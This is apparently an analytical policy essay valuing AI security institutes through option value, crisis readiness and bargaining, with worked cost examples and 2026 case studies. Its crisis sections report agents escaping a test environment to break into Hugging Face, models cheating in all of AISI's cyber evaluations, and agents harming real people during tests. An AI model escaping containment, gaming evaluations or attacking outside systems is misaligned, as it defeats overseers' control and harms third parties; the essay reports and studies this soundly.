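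This comparison works only if neither team sees the other's results until both have finished. Before a release, withholding results would be safe and would delay repairs by a few weeks. Once the product is in use, it would leave customers exposed.

A comparison between companies that work with the institutes and companies that don't would be less convincing, because a company that invites outside testers probably also spends more on its own testing. The 17-day interruption to AISI's access in September 2026 is closer to an experiment because the developers did not choose it. If models from that period turned out to have more weaknesses after release than similar models from before and after, AISI's absence would be a plausible reason. But the interruption could have affected only a few models, and American agencies were reviewing them in the meantime.

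Government decisions need a different kind of record because an official who has seen a finding can rarely say with confidence what she would have done without it. Before the test, she could write down her plan and what she would do after each possible result, and the institute could later check what she did. If her plan is the same for every result, the institute can ask her what result would change it.

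## Option value for later regulation

A finding that no official can act on today may become useful if a legislature later passes a law that lets someone act on it. Economists call this option value, but they use the term in several senses.

### Keeping a choice open

The idea comes from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), and Claude Henry, in work published the same year, asked when a government should allow building on wild land. Because development can't be undone, waiting has an extra benefit if people will learn more about the land's worth in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value.

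Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the calculation for two periods. Let P be the benefit in the second period if the land is still wild, and D the benefit if it has been developed. Nobody knows either figure yet. A government that leaves the land alone and learns nothing will later pick whichever has the higher expected value, E[P] or E[D]. If it learns the true figures first, it can pick the larger one in every case. The difference is:

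Option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

By the same reasoning as in Good's theorem about free evidence, this can't be negative.

Their example, which uses partly invented figures, concerns a wild relative of corn that botanists found in the mountains of Mexico. It grows back every year, so breeding from it might save farmers from replanting. The expected future benefit is $0.76 billion from preserving the land and $3.11 billion from developing it. But the plant might turn out to be worth more than the development, and the chance to find out before choosing has an option value of $328 million. The government should therefore develop at once only if that would bring at least $328 million more than preservation in the first period.

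*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that this figure differs from the value of information. If developing at once would bring $500 million more in the first period, the government should go ahead, and research on the plant is worth nothing to it. The option value is still $328 million, because that figure assumes the government has left the land alone. If developing at once would bring only $200 million more, the government should wait, and the research is worth the remaining $128 million. The OECD, in *Quasi-option value*, prefers to use the term for this net gain. By either definition, a large option value is not enough to justify waiting, because waiting may cost more.

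When people say an AI institute has option value, they may mean flexibility, learning or readiness. Flexibility means a government can still act later, because it has the legal means and nothing irreversible, such as the release of a dangerous open-weight model, has happened. Learning means having better information before choosing. Readiness means being able to act soon after choosing, which matters most in an emergency. An institute provides learning and some readiness, but flexibility depends mainly on legislators and developers.

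Learning and flexibility are complements, so each is worth more when the other is present. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, tied the value of staying flexible to how much information a person expects to receive. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning is a reason to hold back from irreversible commitments whenever information is worth more to people with more freedom to act.

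### The value of a finding before the law exists

Suppose private power companies own the computer systems in the hardening example, and the government can't order them to harden the systems unless Parliament passes a new law. If the law already existed, the test would be worth £23.9 million. Suppose the law has a 0.3 probability of passing, and a finding made today has a 0.5 probability of still being informative if the law passes. If the finding is out of date, the government ignores it. The test is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.5 × £23.9 million, or about £3.6 million.

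The table gives the test's value, in £ million, for other probabilities.

| Chance that the law passes | Finding certain to be out of date | Finding has an even chance of being informative | Finding certain to be informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 12.0 | 23.9 |

If the value starts at 3.6, doubling either probability adds 3.6, but doubling both adds 10.8. A government gains nothing from a good test if it has no law, and in this example it gains nothing from a law without a test either, because it wouldn't order any hardening at a 5 percent chance of danger.

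The symmetry disappears if the danger looks more likely. At a probability of 20 percent, the government would order hardening without a test, so the law alone would reduce its expected loss from 200 to 100. Adding the test would reduce it by only another 13.6, and the test would still be worth nothing without the law. Campaigners who want powers before more research therefore have the strongest case if they already think the danger is substantial.

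The figure of 3.6 assumes that officials can tell when a finding is out of date. Suppose they can't, and that an outdated test would have raised an alarm for 13.5 percent of models whether they were dangerous or not. Acting on its alarms would lose 2.7 on average, and the value of today's test would fall from 3.6 to about 3.2. An institute could avoid this small loss by printing an expiry date on each finding.

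A finding can also make the law more likely to pass. If it raised the probability of passage by five percentage points, and the institute could run a new test once the law was in force, that would add 0.05 × 23.9, or about 1.2, to the finding's value. In this example, persuading legislators is worth only a third as much as the finding's later use.

Standing capacity lets an institute run new tests, which findings on file do not. With a 0.3 chance of a law, an institute that can test again when the law passes is worth 7.2 to the government, twice as much as the old finding. If each test costs 2 and the institute runs it only when needed, the net value is 6.6. But the government has to pay testers every year, including years when no law passes, while a file costs almost nothing to keep.

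### How quickly findings age

AISI's figures suggest that a 0.5 chance of staying informative is too high for a measurement of hacking ability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied. A minister planning a year ahead would have expected the length to grow 2.8-fold using the first estimate and 5.9-fold using the second.

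The tests were also becoming too easy. The longest task in the set would take a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per task, because without the limit, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a figure. The limit makes models easier to compare, but the results understate what models can do, and an attacker with a bigger budget could exceed it.

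A finding about a model can become outdated even if the model keeps its name. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. If a law required only one test of each named product, a later version like this would not have to be tested.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations with the National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models, with their safeguards turned off, had solved the hardest simulation in every completed run. That simulation has stronger defenses than The Last Ones, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt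 at it. A finding from that model's results that models couldn't break into a better-defended network would not have held for its successors.

The testing nonprofit METR reported in a November update that AI research skills in models are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). AISI's *Technical primer* warns that if AI systems speed up AI research, progress could outpace the ability to measure it.

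Findings that AI can do something dangerous stay useful for longer than findings that it can't. Once a model has broken into a network, it remains true that AI can do this, and later models can usually do it too. A finding that models can't do something goes out of date when a later model can. In 2023, models succeeded in 5 percent of the AI Security Institute's self-replication tests, which cover the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. By 2025, the institute reports, they succeeded in 60 percent, so the earlier result stopped being reassuring within two years.

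Findings about general patterns stay valid longer than scores for particular models, and legislators mostly need the patterns. A minister who must decide whether to order hardening next month needs to know what current models can do, while a committee drafting a statute needs to know whether safeguards regularly fail, whether outside testers can find the failures and whether companies let them look. AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, which is useful evidence on the first two questions even though developers have since repaired many of the weaknesses.

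Standing capacity can also decline over time or lapse suddenly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset, and staff can leave. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The White House's request to withhold American models from AISI came before the pause ended, so for several days in late September AISI had neither normal access to the newest American models nor its full range of tests. A government passing a law that week would have had to rely on information already on file.

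### Laws already passed

If the institutes' work has option value, some legislature should eventually use it. Three recent measures can be checked for such use: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The EU code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most powerful models promise to test for dangerous capabilities, define in advance which risks they will accept and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. AISI works in much the same way, but so do METR and the developers' own safety teams, so the resemblance doesn't show whose example the drafters followed. A firmer connection between AISI and the code is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired one of the drafting groups and led the International AI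 Safety Report, a scientific review for which AISI provided the secretariat.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use and how they take account of national and international standards. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act three months later, and agreed amendments brought it close to California's law. Both laws cover developers based on their revenue and the computing power used to train their models, so an institute's findings about a model's abilities don't affect whether the law applies.

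SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given the American institute a more explicit role by requiring developers to consider its guidance. SB 53 refers to national standards, which leaves room for guidance from CAISI or NIST but doesn't oblige anyone to follow it.

The institutes' methods may therefore have influenced these measures, but it is hard to identify a clause that would be different without a particular finding. This is partly because the state laws mainly require disclosure, and a legislator can favor disclosure without knowing how well any model can hack. The findings would matter more to a law that banned something or required a particular defense. They may also matter more when lawmakers revise existing laws. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to reconsider the law's main definitions every year in light of recent evidence,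 starting by 1 January 2027.

### Openings in 2027

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord. It provides for independent audits, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

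Officials and the companies agreed on the accord's first dates on 3 December. Each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year but faces no penalty for being late, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Reviews by company boards are also scheduled for January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

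This is an unusually good opening for CAISI, because someone has to decide what a competent audit involves and CAISI has spent years on that question. It needs no new law, so somebody can almost certainly act, but the companies remain free to do little. Comments on CAISI's draft guide to measuring uplift also close in February, after the standards are due, so the people writing the standards will have to work from the draft or finish without the guide.

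The January text could outlast the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. If it does, officials would probably start from standards that the companies had already accepted. However, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

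Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature. Committees can use findings in hearings well before any law passes, and can ask CAISI's staff for results that the centre has stopped publishing. A statute may take most of the two-year Congress. If the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 28-fold over those two years, so members would do better to write a bill that provides for CAISI's ability to test than one that relies on its latest scores.

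On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Business Quarter reported that Burnham indicated these principles should come before a British AI bill. Making the bill wait for an uncertain agreement lowers the chance of a law. If the agreement had a 50 percent chance, and a bill then had a 60 percent chance of passing, the chance of a law would be 30 percent, as in the example above. Waiting would also add a year or more, making today's findings less useful. The talks could still use AISI's testing methods, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use its Inspect software.

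### When evidence becomes a reason to wait

A company that wanted no regulation might also recommend waiting for more evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such calls to delay rules. They also argue that if governments demand a high standard of proof, they will systematically neglect some kinds of risk. On this view, an institute that does good research could cause harm, because governments would always have another study worth waiting for.

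The British record gives the objection some support. In 2023, DSIT said that AISI's work would inform regulation. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek legislation on the most powerful models. At the end of 2026 there is still no bill. But ministers now attribute the delay to the risk of losing access to foreign technology, so a government without an institute might have waited just as long.

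Option value is a weaker argument for waiting to regulate AI than it is in the land example, where waiting keeps the valley wild. Companies go on releasing models while a government waits, so delay doesn't keep the world as it is. The OECD makes the same point about climate change, where spending on control may be irrecoverable, but the warming that builds up during a delay may be irreversible too.

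In the hardening example, suppose the government already has its law, thinks the chance of danger is 20 percent, and must wait a month for the test result. The expected loss is £100 million if it orders hardening at once and £86.4 million if it waits, so waiting gains £13.6 million. Now suppose that, if the model is dangerous, the month's delay causes an extra £100 million of harm that later hardening can't undo. That adds £20 million to the expected loss from waiting, so the government should act immediately. It should wait only if the extra harm would be less than £68 million. At a 5 percent chance of danger, however, the expected loss from waiting is £31.1 million, including the harm from delay, compared with £70 million from ordering hardening at once. People who disagree about delay may therefore agree about the value of evidence but disagree about how dangerous the models already look.

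Waiting also helps only if the evidence will be good enough when it arrives. If the test caught 60 percent of dangerous models instead of 80, a government that initially put the chance of danger at 20 percent would order hardening even if the test found none, so waiting would not have changed its decision. The warnings that AI is becoming harder to measure are therefore a reason to avoid delay as well as to spend more on tests.

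Some learning may happen only after release. Fisher and Hanemann call it "a very important assumption" that nobody learns what wild land was worth by developing it. The equivalent assumption is doubtful for AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warns in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that dangerous capabilities may emerge only once people are using a system. It concludes that governments should ban the riskiest kinds of system before anyone builds them. One could instead conclude that regulators would learn things from a cautious release that they could not learn in a laboratory. That is reasonable if the developer can withdraw the model, but much less reasonable if anybody can download it.

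Casper and his coauthors argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and their list of 15 goals for regulators includes setting up government institutes to study AI risks. A legislature can require companies to disclose tests and report incidents without first settling how dangerous AI is, roughly as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do.

Governments can decide in advance which test results will trigger stricter measures. Suppose that in 2025 Parliament had passed a law requiring power companies to harden their systems once any model completed The Last Ones without human help. The duty would have begun in April 2026. If Parliament had considered the defenses in The Last Ones too weak and chosen Zero Energy as the trigger instead, the duty would have begun in late 2026. Legislators are well placed to choose the trigger, which depends on how they weigh the cost of hardening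 too early against the harm from hardening too late. Choosing it beforehand also prevents anyone from demanding a harder test after seeing the result.

At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. But the companies set these thresholds and can change them. The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

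The US government sets the threshold for covered frontier models, so developers can't change it. Outsiders can't see it because the measuring process is classified. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the wider voluntary framework it finalized in August. A secret threshold can still commit officials to act, but Congress and the public can't tell whether those officials have raised it.

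A fixed threshold also commits the government to acting on any mistakes in the test. Obeying every alarm from the poor test described earlier would be worse than having no test. And a test that was demanding in April may be easy by December. To deal with this, a law could specify the danger and the response but let the institute update the test. The institute would then come close to holding regulatory power, since its results would trigger a legal duty. Developers would have more reason to dispute those results or withhold their models, so Parliament would probably have to give the institute a right of access.

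## Being ready for a crisis

Governments can sometimes act on a finding without a new law. When the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, it used an export-control directive addressed to a single company, which Mayer Brown identifies as an "is-informed letter". The department had the power it needed but seems to have had little information. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, officials had given the company only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness. Four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both models before their launch, according to a transcript by Westminster Brief. It is unclear whether anyone in Washington asked what AISI knew.

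In an emergency, officials often have wide powers but little time, so they mainly lack an understanding of the situation. Readiness value is the expected gain from having an institute that can supply that understanding before they must decide, compared with assembling a team after the crisis begins.

### Meeting the deadline

A result that arrives after a decision can't affect it. Suppose the department in the hardening example must decide by Friday, and the test result will come on Monday. On Friday the department does nothing, as it would without a test. The result might help with a later decision, but it has no value for Friday's, however accurate it is.

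Now suppose that a crisis requiring this decision has a probability of 0.2 each year. An institute with staff, tools and access already in place can run the test in time, and a new team can't. The test is worth £23.9 million when it arrives in time, so the standing capacity adds 0.2 × 23.9, or about £4.8 million a year. More generally:

Readiness value = c × V × (r − n)

Here *c* is the yearly probability of a crisis, *V* is the value of a timely result, and *r* and *n* are the probabilities that the standing institute and a new team would meet the deadline. If *r* is 0.9 and *n* is 0.1, the standing institute adds £3.8 million of value a year. If the crisis develops slowly enough that a new team would also meet the deadline, the standing institute adds nothing by this measure.

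AISI costs £66 million a year, nearly 14 times the £4.8 million in the example. Readiness alone would justify its budget only if a typical crisis involved about 14 decisions of this size, or a few much larger ones. This is plausible because one test of a model can inform every bank, hospital and power company that has to decide whether to harden its systems.

A standing institute can still fail to test a model in time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards against hacking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI had been unable to test the final version properly, so outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for it.

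### Claude Mythos in spring 2026

The best-documented test of a standing institute began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company withheld the model from broad release because it feared the model could expose unknown security flaws, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026).

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which had received the model in advance, described its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI used capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also finished The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack's 32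 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI stated the limits of these results. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A month later, a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

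AISI had tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on the same tasks. It was also working with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the two had just written a post together, *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. A team that started in April would have had no earlier results of its own and no existing relationship with the NCSC.

The British response went as follows:

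- 1 April: In a letter to the Treasury Committee, the MPs who oversee financial policy, the Bank of England's deputy governor denied that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The letter is Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.
- 7 April: Anthropic announced Mythos. The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held an urgent meeting with American bank chiefs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).
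- 12 April: The Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which also regulates financial firms, were in urgent talks with the NCSC and major banks, according to Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026).
- By 14 April: AISI published its evaluation, within a week of the announcement according to CEPA, a think tank.
- 15 April: Two ministers cited AISI's results in an open letter to business leaders, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*.
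- 22 April: The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, through which the Bank and the industry plan for disruption, discussed Mythos and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).
- 15 May: The Bank, the Treasury and the FCA issued a joint statement telling financial firms to find and fix weaknesses faster and to plan for quick recovery.
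- May and June: The resilience group brought firms together with the NCSC and AISI, then issued guidance that the NCSC had helped to develop, according to Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor.
- 25 June: The committee sent Treasury Committee's *Correspondence to Bank of England on frontier AI models* (2026), and wrote to the FCA and the NCSC the same day.
- 9 July: Bailey replied with an account of what the Bank had done. The NCSC replied a week later.

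Much of this would have happened without AISI. American officials met the bankers on the day of the announcement, and British regulators were in talks before AISI published anything. AISI had already tested the model, so it could have briefed them privately. The minister in the Lords said it had worked with the NCSC on advice to companies and regulators. But officials also went straight to the developer. At Bailey's request, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

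Some of the resulting policies also predate Mythos. Bailey wrote that the Treasury was about to designate the first "critical third parties", outside suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system. The Treasury Committee had already called for this in its AI inquiry, and by mid-April the committee's chair was complaining of the Treasury's "apparent inertia" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

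AISI's findings don't seem to have changed the advice to businesses much. Kendall and Jarvis asked boards to discuss cyber risk, get a government-backed certificate for basic precautions and sign up for the NCSC's free warning service. They acknowledged that the government recommended the same measures against ordinary attacks. The regulators' joint statement introduced no new expectations and didn't mention AISI. New Zealand's cyber agency gave similar advice. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, told Sky News in an interview carried by Radio Royal that the new models were "not finding new attacks", but he wanted organizations to act with "10 times urgency".

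If the same precautions are right whatever the test shows, the test doesn't help people choose them, but it can still be useful if it persuades people to take them sooner. A board that dismissed Anthropic's warning as marketing might believe a government laboratory, though the letter's effect on businesses is unknown.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet drew a much calmer reaction when it launched. If officials had been reacting to measurements, the two models should have alarmed them about equally. Some of the difference is reasonable, because officials were already preparing when GPT-5.5 arrived. But the difference also suggests that Anthropic's announcement did more to start the response than any test result.

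AISI's clearest contribution came after the first alarm, when Bailey cited its evaluation of GPT-5.5 as evidence that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind. This matters because a regulator might rely on one company to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but can't count on every future developer to do the same. Bailey also warned, as AISI had in April, that success in simulations doesn't prove a model can reliably attack well-defended targets.

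In July the Bank was considering whether to require stronger recovery plans for the most important financial systems, such as the ability to rebuild them from nothing in an isolated environment. Such a requirement would presumably cost banks far more than basic precautions, and its value depends on how well models can attack well-defended systems. AISI's findings may therefore be more useful for that decision than they were for the open letter.

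Some of the findings were reported inaccurately. CEPA wrote that AISI had warned Mythos could hack "previously secure critical infrastructure", but AISI had tested it only on simulations with weak defenses, and it had failed the industrial one. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that AI capabilities were doubling every four months. AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, and it covered only the length of hacking tasks. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, compared with about sixfold at AISI's rate.

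### Warning time

When a closed model has a dangerous skill, defenders have until an open-weight model matches it to prepare. AISI's 2026 estimate of this lag is four to seven months, based on giving old closed models and new open ones the same tests.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap of four months. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI has fewer simulations than short tasks, so it considers the evidence for the longer gap weaker.

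The open models' safeguards barely slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with either Claude model, although DeepSeek's model was less capable in those simulations. Criminals who couldn't afford many attempts with a closed model might therefore be able to afford them with an open one.

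Adding four to seven months to 7 April suggests that an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview will arrive between early August and early November 2026. That forecast is shaky. AISI warned that its measured gap doesn't predict how soon open models will match jumps as large as those of Mythos and GPT-5.5. In June, Uren (2026) argued that open-weight models had already closed the gap, making the debate over Mythos moot. However, The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint AISI and CAISI test in July but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

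As of 26 October, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* listed no later test of an open-weight model's hacking ability, so AISI's publications can't show whether the forecast came true. One possible reason for the lack of a later test is that AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident of its own.

The length of the warning affects the value of a finding. Suppose hardening takes five months and prevents no harm if a dangerous open-weight model arrives before it is finished. The department starts when a closed model raises an alarm at its release, and that model's safeguards hold. If the gap is equally likely to be anywhere from four to seven months, the department finishes in time with probability 2/3. A correct alarm then saves 2/3 × 800 − 60, or about £473 million on average, instead of £740 million. The test's value falls from £23.9 million to:

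0.04 × 473 − 0.095 × 60 = 13.2

With a gap of six to ten months, as in most of 2025, the department would always have finished in time. It would also finish in time if the institute tested the closed model and raised the alarm a month before release. In this example, that month of early access is worth £10.7 million, nearly as much as the rest of the test's value.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

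In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped them. OpenAI then investigated with Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike, and asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. Three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and published their findings in late August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

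OpenAI's account doesn't name a government institute among the investigators, but it uses AISI's earlier measurements to explain how capable such models had become. On 4 August, the NCSC called for stronger safeguards without discussing any individual case, according to UK Defence Journal. AISI commented that harm could come from capable agents inside a company's own research, as well as from people misusing public models, UKTN (2026) reported. In September, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was still asking the AI minister what assessment the government had made (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The institutes supplied background and commentary in public, though they may also have helped in private.

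AISI had relevant expertise. In March it had published a way to measure whether AI agents can break out of their test environments. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. But AISI had no legal right to see OpenAI's records, and METR's investigators got access because OpenAI invited them.

No institute is known to have heard of the attack in time to help stop it. According to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI found evidence of their escape only on 18 or 19 July. They add that no federal law requires companies to report such incidents. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had also missed warning signs weeks earlier. A duty to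 report escapes promptly would probably have helped governments more here than extra testers.

Governments still had decisions to make afterwards, such as whether to restrict this kind of testing. According to The Decoder, METR says a full independent investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A minister who must decide within days needs the narrower kind. An institute would be well placed to carry it out if the developer let the institute's staff in.

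### Preparing for an unknown crisis

Skeptics can point out that the next crisis may not resemble the one an institute has prepared for. Mythos was close to what AISI expected, a new model with unusual hacking skill that the developer shared before release. At Hugging Face, the danger came from a developer's internal test, at a stage when an institute may not have seen the model. Parts of the incident surprised even one of its investigators, who described them in Planned Obsolescence.

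This objection reduces the value of readiness but doesn't eliminate it. If the institute has prepared for the kinds of crisis that make up half of the total, and its general skills preserve a fifth of the value in the other half, the value falls from £4.8 million a year to £2.9 million (0.6 × 4.8). Skills such as reading an agent's records and building a test quickly should be useful in many kinds of crisis. The British government had also thought about something like the July incident. When an MP asked in February how the government was preparing for a loss of control over AI, Narayan pointed to AISI's research on the problem.

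A second difficulty is that nobody can tell whether an institute is ready until a crisis comes. Claims of readiness are weak evidence. The financial industry declared itself prepared 15 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, yet in July Bailey was still considering whether firms could recover well enough from a severe attack. A government also learns little about an institute's value from years without a crisis. If the chance of a crisis is 20 percent each year, there is about a 33 percent chance of none in five years, so a government could easily abolish a useful institute just before it needed one.

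Exercises would provide better evidence. An outside examiner could give the institute an unfamiliar model without notice, describe a decision that a minister must take in five days, and record whether the institute gave a usable answer in time. In ten exercises, an institute that usually meets half of such deadlines would have about a 1 percent chance of meeting nine or more, while one that usually meets 90 percent would have a 74 percent chance. Ten real crises would take about 50 years to occur at the rate in the example.

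An exercise can't show whether the institute will have access to the model when a real crisis comes. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time when it launched Mythos 5.1. The government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If AISI had a one in four chance of lacking access when a crisis came, the £4.8 million a year would fall to £3.6 million.

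## Bargaining with developers and other governments

When a developer leaves an institute out of its tests, the institute can ask again, and the developer's answer depends on the institute's leverage. Leverage is the ability to change another party's choice by changing what that party expects if it refuses. An institute's findings can make regulation more likely. The institute can also threaten to publish its results or to disclose that a company turned it away, or it can offer useful help that the company would lose by refusing.

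### When a threat is enough

The basic model of voluntary agreements comes from environmental economics. In "Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?" (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli studied why a polluter might agree to clean up when no law requires it. The polluter may expect that refusing would bring a law that costs more. In its simplest form, the condition for a company to comply is:

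C < p × R

Here *C* is the cost of complying, *R* is what regulation would cost the company, and *p* is the probability that the government will regulate if the company refuses.

Suppose an institute asks a developer for early access to its models. Granting access would cost the developer £8 million, and regulation would cost it £100 million. If the probability of regulation is 0.05, refusing has an expected cost of £5 million, so the developer refuses. If a finding raises the probability to 0.15, the expected cost of refusing rises to £15 million, so the developer grants access without any new law.

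The finding works because it moves the probability past 0.08, so an increase from 0.05 to 0.07 would achieve nothing. An increase from 0.15 to 0.25 wouldn't change the developer's answer to this request, but it would let the government ask for more, since the developer would accept any cost up to £25 million. In Segerson and Miceli's model, how much the polluter concedes depends on the strength of the threat and on who has the bargaining power. A voluntary agreement backed by a weak threat can therefore achieve less than a law would.

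The simple condition assumes that complying removes the threat of regulation. If regulation might follow anyway, with probability *r*, the developer complies only when C < (p − r) × R. Suppose a finding is so alarming that the probability of regulation is 0.15 if the developer refuses and 0.10 if it complies. Complying then saves an expected £5 million, which is less than C, so the developer refuses. Findings are most useful for bargaining when they concern a danger the developer can reduce.

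A threat against a whole industry can also fail even though every developer would be better off if they all complied. Suppose there are six developers, and each refusal raises the probability of regulation by three percentage points. Refusing saves a developer £8 million and costs it £3 million in expected regulation, so all six refuse. Together they raise the probability by 18 points, which costs each of them £18 million. A government can avoid this problem by threatening one company at a time.

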